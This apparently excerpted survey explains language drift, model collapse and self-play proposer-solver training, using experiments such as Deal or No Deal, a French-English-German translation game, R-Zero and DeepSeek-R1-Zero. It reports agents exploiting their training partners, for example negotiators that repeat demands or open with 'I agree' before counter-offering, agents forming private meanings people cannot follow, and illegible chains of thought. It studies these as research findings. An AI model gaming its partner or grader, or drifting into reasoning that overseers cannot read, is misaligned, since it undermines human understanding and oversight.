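# Language drift and model collapse as precedents for drift in self-play language-model training

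## Three training loops in which models learn from model output

Language drift and model collapse are two kinds of deterioration that researchers have observed in models that learn largely from model output. In language drift, an agent's messages move away from the natural language it first learned while training rewards it for success at a task. In model collapse, generative models degrade over successive generations of training on model-made data, often losing rare cases first, though definitions of the term differ. Proposer-solver training, a newer practice, also feeds a language model its own output. A proposer writes problems and a solver learns by answering them, and the two may be separate models or roles of the same model. Problem drift is a neutral name for how the problems change during training. This change may be harmful, or it may be intended, as when problems get harder as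 the solver improves.

### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that appear in it. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make a very large body of text as probable as possible. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the large base model Llama 3.1 405B continues a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then runs on into loosely related web text.

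Pretraining minimises the negative log-likelihood, the sum of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average per token. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average negative log-likelihood is log 4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A text with lower perplexity is more predictable to the model, but not necessarily true. Researchers use these measures in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can score human text with the model under study to find out how well it still predicts people's writing, or score the model's own text with a fixed model of human language to find out how ordinary that text looks.

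A supervised update uses the same loss on chosen examples. Each example pairs a question with a good answer, and the update makes that answer more probable. A human doesn't have to write the examples, so supervised updates can train a model on text that another model wrote.

Reinforcement learning needs no model answer to copy. The model, here called a policy, produces an output, some procedure returns a number (the reward), and the update makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Lambert illustrates the cycle with a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target, and that arrives by trial and error at switching the heater on when the room is cold. For a language model the situation is usually a prompt and the action is a complete answer. Policy-gradient methods, of which REINFORCE is the classic one, change the parameters in the direction

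(R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, R is the reward and b is a baseline, often an average reward. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in parameter space that raises the quantity after it fastest. Suppose a model answers one question four times and only one answer earns a reward of 1, the rest 0. With the average, 0.25, as baseline, the correct answer has a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so the update raises the probability of the correct answer and lowers that of the others. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every weight is zero and the question teaches nothing. With every reward fixed at 1 and no baseline, the formula turns into a supervised update on the model's own sample.

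Many such systems add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. The penalty is based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is the sum over all outputs x of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when P and Q are identical.

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many of its word sequences, usually one to four words long, also occur in a human reference. Translations that are too short receive a lower score. If the translation is "a man sits on a bench" and the reference is "a man is sitting on a bench", five of the six single words match, three of the five pairs, one of the four triples and none of the three four-word sequences. The two sentences mean the same thing, so a low BLEU score can reflect only a difference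 in wording.

### A speaker and a listener

The experiments on language drift use variants of the referential game, which *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) traces to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969. A sender receives a picture, say of a pencil, and produces a message. A receiver gets the message and a pool of pictures and has to pick out the pencil.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, built a version of the game with two pictures, a target and a distractor, drawn from a collection of 10,000 cartoon scenes with about six human captions each. In the variants that matter for drift, the speaker first learns some English through supervised training on picture captions. A speaker that starts from nothing invents a code, so it has no English to lose. During the game, the speaker composes a message about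 the target. The listener turns the message and both pictures into lists of numbers and picks the picture whose numbers best match those of the message. The speaker receives a reward of +1 if the pick is correct and −1 if it is wrong, and a REINFORCE update makes the words of the message more or less probable accordingly.

The listener can learn at the same time, through supervised updates towards the right choice, because the experimenters know which picture is the target. Alternatively, they train a listener beforehand on well-chosen human captions and keep it fixed, using it only to provide reward.

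In one round, the target might show Jenny sitting by a fire and the distractor might show her standing under a tree. The speaker sends "jenny is by the fire", the listener picks correctly, and that wording becomes more likely. The reward would be the same +1 if the speaker sent "fire fire fire" and the listener still picked correctly. Captions provide English training data before the game, and in some variants during it, but the reward for a round depends only on the listener's pick.

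### A model and its successors

Research on model collapse removes the game and the reward. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues describe a cycle of fitting and sampling. Fit a model to a dataset, draw a new dataset from the model, fit the next model to that, and continue. They write the distribution behind each new dataset as a mixture

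p(next) = α p(model) + β p(previous) + γ p(original),

with shares α, β and γ that sum to 1. The case α = 1 is the pure loop, in which each model learns only from its predecessor's samples. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, use a simpler form with a single number λ for the synthetic share, the remainder being human data.

For example, if three of 1,000 sentences mention herons, a model trained on them might learn to mention herons with a probability of about 0.003 per sentence. A new sample of 1,000 sentences from that model will contain three such sentences on average, but it may contain six or none. If it contains none, the next model has no example of a heron to learn from.

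This loop uses only supervised updates, and nobody scores the samples. Decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text, can still introduce selection. If it favours the likeliest continuations, it leaves out unusual ones before the next model trains. In their language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues generated text by beam search, which keeps several high-probability continuations as candidates, and prompted each generation with passages from the original dataset. Some outside text therefore entered the loop even when they kept none of it as training data.

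A generational loop can deteriorate even when the task stays the same and there is no attacker. This distinguishes its deterioration from two related problems. Catastrophic forgetting, as Xie and Hu explain, arises when a model learns new tasks that overwrite old ones, and data poisoning requires an attacker who plants bad examples.

### A proposer and a solver

Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires a stock of questions with known answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced that stock with problems the model proposes and a Python interpreter. A single language model both proposes the problems and solves them. Each problem consists of a program, an input, and the output the program produces from that input.

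Suppose the proposer writes a program that sorts a list and returns the second item, together with the input [7, 2, 9]. Python runs it and gets 7. The system can turn this triplet into a deduction task, in which the solver receives the program and the input and has to predict 7. It can also make an abduction task, in which the solver receives the program and the output and has to find an input. An answer of [1, 7, 8] would also be correct, because the check runs the program on the solver's input and compares outputs. In an induction task, the solver receives several input-output pairs and a short message describing the program, and has to write a program that also works on pairs it was not given.

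One round of training goes as follows.

1. The proposer receives a task type and some earlier problems from a stored collection, with an instruction to write something different. For induction it receives an existing program and adds inputs and a message.
2. Python executes the proposal. The system rejects programs that fail or return nothing, that use certain risky packages, or that give different outputs on two runs.
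3. Every valid problem joins the collection, whether or not it earns the proposer a reward.
4. The solver attempts the problems, and Python checks the answers.
5. A policy-gradient update changes the shared model for both roles at once, with a separate baseline for each combination of role and task type.

The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds, and it is zero for problems that the solver always or never gets right. Apart from the interpreter and the pretrained model, the only outside inputs are the written instructions, the list of forbidden packages, and one starting triplet, a program that returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues note that the loop could start without the triplet. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) describes the scheme as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards over a distribution of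 tasks that the proposer creates. By that description, the scheme's novelty is the source of its tasks, since the reward for solving them is a familiar kind.

An interpreter cannot check the answers to most questions, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes the answers from the solver itself. It starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer (called the "Challenger") and a solver, and trains them in turn. While the solver is frozen, the proposer writes mathematics questions and the solver answers each one ten times. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, which the system treats as correct. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers match the pseudo-label, and it is reduced for questions that resemble others in the same batch. *R-Zero* measures this resemblance with BLEU, which usually compares a translation with a reference but here measures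 the overlap between two generated questions.

The solver then trains while the proposer stays frozen. The proposer writes 8,000 candidate questions, the solver again answers each ten times, and a question goes into the training set only if three to seven of the answers match the majority answer. This rule is a data gate, a filter on the generated problems used to train the solver. During training, the solver receives a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

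For example, the correct answer to "How many divisors does 360 have?" is 24. If six of the ten answers are 24, the question passes the gate with a correct label. If six are 20, the question also passes, and the solver is then rewarded for answering 20. This is a self-consistency reward, which means it rewards agreement with the model's other answers. Python's check in Absolute Zero is a grounded reward, because its result does not depend on what the model tends to answer.

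| Loop | What the models generate | What selects or rewards it | What the updates change | What enters from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener | Messages about a target picture | The listener's pick, right or wrong | The speaker, and often the listener | Pictures, identity of the target, human captions |
| Successive generations | A new training dataset | No reward; the decoding method may favour likely text | Each new model, by imitation | The original data, and any share of it kept in the mixture |
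| Absolute Zero | Programs, inputs, messages and answers | Validity checks, Python's verdict, the solver's success rate | One model in both roles | Pretrained model, Python, instructions, one starting triplet |
| R-Zero | Questions and sampled answers | Majority vote, agreement gate, penalty for near-repeats | Proposer and solver in turn | Pretrained model and instructions |

### What can drift

Three things can change in these loops, and one can change without the others. One is the wording of messages, which can move away from ordinary English. Lazaridou and colleagues divide this into structural drift (loss of grammar and fluency), semantic drift (loss of literal meaning) and pragmatic drift (a difference between how the trained partner and a human understand the same message). A fixed language model can detect structural drift because it assigns low probability to the affected text. It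 is much less useful for detecting pragmatic drift, since the sentence itself may be flawless.

The distribution of the data or problems can also shift. A proposer might come to write only list-sorting programs, each clearly worded and with the correct output. Inspecting problems one at a time would not reveal this, so one has to compare whole batches over time by topic, difficulty or similarity.

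Clear wording does not guarantee a correct answer. R-Zero may attach the wrong label, 20, to the question about 360 even though the question is in plain English. In Absolute Zero, an output is correct by construction if the program is deterministic, but this guarantee does not cover the message that accompanies an induction task. Zhao and colleagues place no constraint on that message, so it could be vague or wrong even when all the input-output pairs are right. The message is the part of the system most similar to the speaker's message in the referential game.

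The loops are similar enough that Huang and colleagues raise model collapse as a possible hazard of training only on self-generated data. But the loops differ in what they train models to do. A speaker and listener succeed or fail together, whereas a proposer gains nothing from a problem that its solver always gets right. In generational training, each model imitates whatever its predecessor produced, whereas proposer-solver training makes the solver more likely to give rewarded answers and less likely to give others. A cause of drift found in speaker-listener games or generational training therefore carries over to proposer-solver training only if its mechanism is present there, and a remedy carries over only if it acts on that mechanism there. The question is which causes and remedies meet these conditions.

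## How rewards for task success changed agents' English

In the picture game, the speaker's reward depends only on whether the listener picks the right picture. Two earlier experiments, one on bargaining and one on translation, gave this kind of reward to agents that had learned English from human examples. The translation experiment measures drift more clearly, because every message in it has a correct version for comparison. The bargaining experiment better shows how far success with a training partner can differ from success with people.

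### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) set out to build a program that could negotiate with people. It learned from 5,808 dialogues between workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In each dialogue, two workers saw the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and had to agree how to divide them. Each worker had a private list of values that made the whole pool worth 10 points, and the researchers chose the values so that the two could not both score 10. Both scored zero if they entered different deals or ended without a deal after ten turns.

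A recurrent neural network, which processes text one word at a time, first learned to imitate these dialogues. It wrote fluent English but agreed to deals too readily. Lewis and colleagues then had it bargain with a copy of itself in 4,086 simulated conversations. After each one, they updated the model with REINFORCE, using the running average score as the baseline.

The researchers took two precautions to preserve the English. They updated only one of the two negotiators and froze the other, because they had found that updating both "led to divergence from human language", a finding they report in one sentence without figures. They also made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates, an early case of what later researchers called supervised self-play.

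Even with one partner frozen and regular supervised updates, the perplexity of human test messages under the model rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues caution that this need not mean worse English, since a model that bargains differently will also expect different messages. When the model ranked 2,083 human messages by how well each fitted a given point in a dialogue, the average rank of the message a person had actually sent improved slightly, from 521.8 to 517.6. There is therefore little evidence that the English itself got worse in this setup.

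The scores changed much more.

| Negotiator | Opponent | Average score, failed deals counted as 0 | Deals reached | Average score in deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Imitation model | 5.4 | 87.9% | 6.2 |
| With reinforcement learning | Imitation model | 7.1 | 89.9% | 7.9 |
| Imitation only | Humans | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| With reinforcement learning | Humans | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |

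Reinforcement learning raised the negotiator's score against its training partner from 5.4 to 7.1 but lowered its score against humans from 4.7 to 4.3. All of that loss came from failed deals, since the negotiator trained this way scored slightly higher than the imitation model in the deals it completed. Lewis and colleagues noticed that it often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. This worked on the simulated partner, but people often chose to walk away with nothing.

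They also report that a stronger version of the negotiator, which simulates the rest of the conversation before choosing each message, often began messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. This frustrated its human partners. In the human dialogues, messages that begin this way usually come at the end, and the partner rarely goes on bargaining. The researchers suggest that the model therefore predicted that such an opening would get its offer accepted. The messages use ordinary words and correct grammar, so this is closer to pragmatic drift than to a loss of English.

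Kahn (2026) explains in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that Facebook's researchers had only adjusted the experiment's set-up, because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people and a private shorthand was useless for that. Newspapers had wrongly reported in 2017 that Facebook shut down the experiment because its bots had invented a secret language.

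### From French to German by way of English

A bargaining message has no single correct wording, so its drift is hard to measure. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, avoided this problem by turning translation into a game for two agents. Agent A reads a French sentence and writes an English message. Agent B sees only that message and has to translate it into German.

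Both agents first learned to translate from transcripts of talks. They then played the game on Multi30k, a collection of 30,000 pictures with captions in several languages. The game used the French and German captions, and the researchers kept the English ones aside to measure drift. Agent B learned through supervised updates towards the correct German caption, given whatever message it had received. Agent A learned by REINFORCE with the reward

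R = log p_B(German caption | English message),

where p_B is the probability that agent B assigns to the caption. If B gives the correct German a probability of 0.01, the reward is about −4.6, and if the probability rises to 0.1 the reward rises to −2.3. The human English caption appears nowhere in the formula.

During training, agent A's messages grew very long because A had no incentive to end a sentence and kept repeating the same word. Lee and colleagues therefore capped each message at the length of the French sentence. Without the cap, length alone would have lowered the BLEU score, making it a poorer measure of word choice.

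Averaged over three runs, the BLEU score of the German output rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while that of the English messages fell from 27.18 to 12.38. In a comparison run, training only agent B and keeping agent A fixed raised the German score to 22.37 and left the English unchanged. About three quarters of the improvement in German was therefore possible without drift, and the remaining two points came with a loss of nearly fifteen points in English.

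The messages showed structural drift as well as changes in wording. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, agent A wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" until it reached the length limit. Agent B's German translation still mentioned a man, although the word "man" wasn't in agent A's message.

There was also semantic drift. In one of the trained models, agent A began to write "punk" to mean "child". Of the 35 development examples whose English caption contains "child", Lee and colleagues found "punk" in agent A's messages for 15. Nothing in the training data connects the two words, so the agents must have learned the new meaning during the game. Given the message "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", agent B produced a German sentence about a child sitting on a rock, identical to the human caption.

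### What a fluency reward and pictures repaired

Lee and colleagues first tried to hold agent A to English by adding a second term to its reward:

R = log p_B(German caption | message) + β_LM log p_LM(message).

Here p_LM is the probability of the message under a separate language model already trained on English text, and β_LM is the term's weight. With a language model trained on WikiText103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the English score recovered from 12.38 to 21.63. Language models trained on picture captions, which are closer in style to the task, raised it to about 25. The German score also rose, to 26.88 with the Wikipedia model.

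The added term depends only on the message, not on the French sentence. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the intended message is about two elephants and a lion, but "democracy is a political system" would still count as perfectly good English. Only the first term connects the message to the French sentence, and it does so through agent B, which can learn to interpret a wrong word as the intended one. A fluent sentence with the wrong content can therefore score well on both terms.

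With the fluency reward, agent A's message about the man in the black jacket became nearly grammatical but omitted the jacket's color. Overall, agent A used an adjective from the human reference in 21% of cases with the fluency reward, compared with 32% under the plain task reward. The messages also acquired stray quotation marks, which are common in the text that language models learn from but rare in captions. Swaps like "punk" for "child" still occurred, though less often.

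To protect meaning, the researchers turned to the pictures. They used a model trained to match images with captions, and added its judgement of how well the message fits the picture:

R = log p_B(German caption | message) + β_G log p_G(picture | message).

When Lee and colleagues combined the picture term with the fluency term, the English score rose from 21.63 to 23.65 and the German score rose to 27.87. The share of adjectives recovered to 33%, and they found no further cases of swapped words. The picture term did little for the English score on its own, reaching only 14.20, so it works as a supplement to the fluency term. It still helped when the language model was trained on more English text. With a model trained on Wikipedia and two caption collections, the English score was 23.60, and adding the picture term raised it to 24.75. The reward is grounded because the picture comes from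 outside the two agents, although the model that compares the message with the picture can make mistakes.

| Reward for agent A | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None, before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| None, only agent B trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task and pictures | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task and fluency (Wikipedia) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task, fluency (Wikipedia) and pictures | 23.65 | 27.87 |

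These results also matter for anyone who monitors drift with a language model. Messages from the run with fluency alone had a slightly lower negative log-likelihood than those from the run with both fluency and pictures, so the language model scored them as more like English. But they matched the human captions less closely, so they were further from what the agent should have written.

### Why any code the partner can read scores equally

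These results follow from the fact that the reward depends only on the German output. Suppose agent A turns each source sentence into a message, and agent B translates that message into German. If agent A then changes its messages by a fixed one-to-one rule, such as swapping "punk" and "child", and agent B reverses the change before translating, the German output stays the same, and so does the reward. A task reward therefore does not favor English over any other code that the partner can read.

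Agent A's vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens allows roughly 10^43 different ten-token messages, so the number of possible codes is enormous. Pretraining starts the two agents with English, but during the game the task reward does not correct updates that move them away from it. The reward also does little to preserve words that barely help agent B. Lee and colleagues found that agent A reduced its use of very frequent words the most, possibly because they give little information about which caption is meant.

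Freezing the partner removes much of this freedom, because a message then earns reward only if the original partner can use it. But the partner responds to every string of words, including strings that no person would write, and it has weaknesses that a person lacks. Lewis and colleagues' negotiator exploited one of them by repeating its demands. A frozen partner therefore constrains the speaker to English as that partner interprets it, which only approximates how a person would.

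Language drift requires only that some text lies between the input and the rewarded output, and that no part of the training depends on how that text reads. It can happen even when the two agents have the same goal and the reward has no mistakes. Proposer-solver training has at least one such text, the reasoning that the solver writes before its answer.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Before they answer, reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. The model reads these steps as it writes more, so one network is both speaker and listener, and every update changes both roles. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University who also works for Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful chains of thought.

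The best-known example of a change in such text is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic problems, starting directly from a base model without supervised fine-tuning. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were enclosed in the right markers. The researchers deliberately did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought.

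Guo and colleagues suspect that the mixing comes from the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. The training included a KL penalty with a small coefficient of 0.001. The team also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it moved from its starting point.

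For the successor model, R1, the team collected several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning for a supervised stage. It then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

R_language = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

Under the language consistency reward, a chain of thought with 180 English words out of 200 would score 0.9 if English was the target. Guo and colleagues tested the reward's effects by training a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency declined gradually during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics results comparable and made coding results slightly worse. The team accepted the worse coding results because people find the output easier to read.

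The language-consistency reward is a weaker constraint than Lee and colleagues' fluency term. It counts words without regard to their order or meaning, so a jumble of English words would receive the full reward, and writing "punk" for "child" would not reduce it. The reward addresses the language mixing that the team had observed, but it does not protect against semantic drift.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, also leave open whether mixing languages counts as drift, since bilingual people switch languages mid-sentence too. A reader of both English and Chinese might follow such a text without difficulty. The base model had learned both languages from human writing, so training mainly weakened its tendency to keep them apart. R1-Zero is good evidence that a reward for answers doesn't prevent the form of the reasoning from changing, but weaker evidence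 that the words in it lose their meaning.

### Measuring drift in reasoning text

Sullivan and Koller formalize the argument about the reward by proving that a reward for correct answers permits unlimited language drift. They define a model's drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model, averaged over prompts. It is large when the model assigns very little probability to reasoning and answers that people would produce.

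The proof uses a series of models that respond to each question, more and more often, with the chain of thought a person would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. Otherwise they behave like the original model. None of them earns less reward than the original, and each tenfold cut in how often they behave like it adds about 2.3 to the drift, so the drift can grow without limit. Under supervised training on a fixed dataset, drift has a finite limit, though it may be high, because the loss keeps rising as the model's probability for the texts in the dataset approaches zero.

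A further theorem shows that limiting drift also limits the best achievable reward, but drift in this sense need not make text less readable. People sometimes answer wrongly, so a model that never does gives zero probability to something people do, and its drift is infinite by this definition even if it writes perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem can hold with no change in the chain of thought. They argue that the result still counts as drift because, on a problem that people usually get wrong, reasoning that still looked human wouldn't support the model's correct answer. That argument has some force for very hard problems, but it doesn't establish that readable reasoning generally reduces performance. In the translation game, the constraints on English improved the German.

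To find out which of the outcomes allowed by the theorems occur in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B) on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised training on the solutions. They counted a chain of thought as legible if a reader could tell where the reasoning was heading. To test this, they cut each chain off at ten points, from the beginning to nine tenths of the way through. They then showed each fragment, without the question, to three other small language models and asked them to predict the answer that the original model had given.

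For Llama and Gemma, text from the reinforcement-learning runs was less legible than text from the supervised runs. Measured as the area between the two legibility curves, the difference was −0.24 for Llama and −0.17 for Gemma, and it persisted when the researchers compared versions of similar accuracy. For Qwen, the difference was close to zero, at 0.02. Some examples from Llama resemble the "punk" case on a small scale. Llama reached the right answer after writing "2 - 25 = 23" for two fewer than 25 in one chain of thought, and after referring to a $100 grooming bill as the cost of the dog in another.

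Sullivan and Koller attribute the exception, Qwen, to how little new behaviour it had to learn. Before training, it already produced the right answer to about 61% of the problems, but it often ran on and invented further questions, so it mostly had to learn to stop. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3% and had to acquire new behaviour, which may have brought new ways of writing with it. The drift also differed between runs. Copies of Llama from separate reinforcement-learning runs understood one another less well than the supervised copies did, and the same was true of Gemma.

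The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three models and one dataset, and Qwen is the only one of the three that already knew the task. The supervised runs also imitated human solutions, so one would expect their text to be easier to follow. The researchers compared two kinds of trained model but did not score the untrained ones, so the experiment shows more directly that legibility differs between training methods than that training moved the models away from their starting point.

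Evidence from larger models also needs care because a model's output can depend on which company hosts it. An earlier study by Jose, which Sullivan and Koller cite, found that R1 often writes illegible chains of thought. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test on 100 difficult science questions, using R1 from a different hosting company. The average illegibility score, graded by another language model, was 2.28, compared with 4.31 for the original host. None of the new responses scored 7 or more, compared with a fifth of the original ones. The new host's R1 also answered more questions correctly. Jose found the rerun convincing. Much of the apparent drift was therefore probably caused by a fault in how the original host ran the model, rather than by the reward.

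Earlier studies also define legibility inconsistently, as Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) note in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. Some ask human readers, some ask a strong language model instead, and some test whether a weaker model can catch bad responses, so a text could pass one of these tests and fail another.

In R-Zero's proposer-solver training, a data gate excludes most questions that are far beyond the solver's ability. If Sullivan and Koller's novelty explanation is right, the solver's reasoning should drift less on the questions that pass than on ones it can hardly ever answer. Their experiments did not test this prediction because they used a fixed set of human-written problems.

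## How agents trained together settle on private or wrong meanings

In the translation game, drift produced wrong words, such as "punk" for "child". Agents that train together can also attach private meanings to messages whose words are all correct. Lazaridou and colleagues named this pragmatic drift and demonstrated it by having people replace the listener in the picture game. A solver rewarded for agreeing with its own other answers could similarly settle on answers that are consistent but wrong.

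### Speakers, partners and people

Lazaridou and colleagues made two sets of 1,000 picture pairs, an easy one and a difficult one in which the target and the distractor look more alike. They first measured how often a person could identify the target from a human caption sent by another person. On the difficult pairs, the receiver picked the right picture 81% of the time when the sender could not see the distractor and chose a caption at random, and 97% of the time when the sender saw both pictures. A speaker that only describes its picture correctly therefore has room to improve, because many true captions fit both pictures.

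The researchers then compared several kinds of speaker.

- A speaker with no English developed a code from the reward alone, using 100 symbols in messages of ten.
- A captioning model learned from human captions, with no reward from the game. It saw only the target.
- Reward fine-tuning started from the captioning model and changed its weights with REINFORCE, with or without a KL penalty towards the original.
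- Multi-task speakers learned from captions and from the reward at the same time, with a weight of 0.1 or 1 on the captions.
- Rerankers left the captioning model frozen. They drew 20 captions from it and learned from the reward only which one to send.

The most successful reranker, the noisy-channel speaker, gives each candidate caption s the score

score(s) = p(target | s, both pictures) × p(s | target).

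Here p(target | s, both pictures) is the speaker's learned estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading s, and p(s | target) is the captioning model's probability for s among the candidates. Suppose the captioning model gives "mike is wearing a hat" a probability of 0.6 and "jenny is by the tent" 0.35. If Mike wears a hat in both pictures, the hat caption leaves the listener to guess between them, so it scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If Jenny is by the tent only in the target, the estimate for that caption might be 0.95, so it scores 0.35 × 0.95 = 0.33 and the speaker sends it. The other reranker, a product of experts, learns directly how well a caption suits a pair of pictures, without modeling the listener.

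Each speaker learned alongside its own listener. Lazaridou and colleagues tested the speakers with these listeners and with people, collecting 400 human judgements per speaker. They also used a fixed language model to score the fluency of the messages.

| Speaker | Success with training partner | Success with people | Log-probability of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code invented from scratch | 0.98 | 0.50 | – |
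| Captioning only | 0.77 | 0.78 | −8.63 |
| Reward fine-tuning, no KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | −442.00 |
| Reward fine-tuning, KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 | −11.75 |
| Multi-task, caption weight 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | −18.08 |
| Multi-task, caption weight 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | −10.68 |
| Product of experts, without caption probability | 0.92 | 0.81 | −10.18 |
| Product of experts, with caption probability | 0.91 | 0.78 | −8.95 |
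| Noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.86 | −10.02 |

All figures are for the difficult pairs. The invented code worked almost perfectly with the agent's partner, but people could only guess at its meaning. Fine-tuning an English-speaking agent without a KL penalty lowered people's success with its messages from 0.78 to 0.62. One of its messages was "it is camping" followed by many more repetitions of "camping". Adding the KL penalty recovered less than half of that loss, raising human success to 0.69, and lowered partner success from 0.82 to 0.79.

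The noisy-channel reranker scored higher with people than any other speaker in the table, although several others scored higher with their training partners. It learned to choose captions that tell the pictures apart, and the reward could not change the model that wrote them. Semantic drift is still possible with reranking, as when the product-of-experts speaker without the caption probability sent "the tent is in the tree" for a tent on the ground.

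A speaker's success with its partner was a poor predictor of its success with people. The fixed listener, which was trained on human captions, predicted this better. It scored 0.63 with the speaker fine-tuned without a KL penalty and 0.84 with the noisy-channel speaker, while people scored 0.62 and 0.86. But for the speaker fine-tuned with a KL penalty, the listener scored 0.77 and people scored only 0.69.

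### True captions with a private meaning

Lazaridou and colleagues use the gap between the partner agent's success and a human's as a proxy for pragmatic drift. A garbled message can produce the same gap, so they ran a further experiment in which every message was fluent and true. A product-of-experts reranker chose each message from captions that people had written for the target. The researchers then varied how many parts of the agents training on the game could change.

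| Parts that the game's reward could change | Success with training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Reranker and speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Reranker and both agents' image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 |

As more parts adapted, the partners understood each other better and people understood the speaker less well. If each human figure is based on 400 judgements, as in the main comparison, its fall from 0.92 to 0.88 is slightly less than two standard errors, which would be modest evidence on its own. The change in the gap between people and the partner is more convincing because it went the same way at both steps, from four points in people's favour to eight points in the partner's.

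In one test round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when this was true of both pictures. A person had to guess, but the listener picked the target. Lazaridou and colleagues explain this as a pact between the agents to give the sentence an extra meaning, perhaps that Mike's hat is yellow or that the target picture is darker. Those meanings are guesses, and a single correct pick could be luck, so the support for the explanation comes from the success rates rather than from this example.

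Agents can convey a private meaning by choosing between two true sentences. Suppose two pictures both show Mike in a hat beside a tree, and the captions for each include "Mike has a hat" and "Mike is by a tree". The agents could adopt a rule in which the speaker mentions the hat when the target is the darker picture and the tree when it is the brighter one. The listener would then always pick the right picture, while a person who reads the sentences literally would pick it half the time.

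Measures of text quality miss such a rule because they score the sentence, not the choice that led to it. "Mike has a hat" is probable English, fits the target, and matches a human caption word for word. It would therefore score well on all the measures of structural and semantic drift that Lazaridou and colleagues used, because none of them takes the distractor into account. Finding the private meaning requires comparing the speaker's choices across many rounds or replacing its partner.

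People also form private conventions in ordinary conversation. When they repeatedly refer to the same odd shapes, they settle on shared descriptions that psychologists call conceptual pacts. *TRACE* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which pairs of people improved from 78% to 96% accuracy over six rounds of a game based on this task, while five leading vision-language models, also tested in pairs, formed no comparable conventions. Those models only conversed, whereas the agents in the picture game changed each other's weights through training. The picture-game result is therefore evidence about joint training, and we should not expect the same pacts whenever two models exchange messages.

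Freezing the listener during training prevents it from settling on private meanings with the speaker. When Lazaridou and colleagues retrained speakers with a fixed listener, success with human listeners rose from 0.69 to 0.75 for fine-tuning with a KL penalty and from 0.81 to 0.86 for the product of experts without the caption probability. It barely changed for the noisy channel, from 0.86 to 0.87, and fell from 0.71 to 0.68 for the multi-task speaker with the lower caption weight. The product-of-experts speaker still did better with the fixed listener (0.93) than with people. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) attributes this remaining kind of drift to speakers exploiting statistical quirks of their listener.

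Listener rewards can also change a speaker's style without making its meanings private. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), vision-language speakers reached success rates of up to 86%, but their descriptions grew to averages of up to 24.4 words.

### A solver that treats its majority answer as correct

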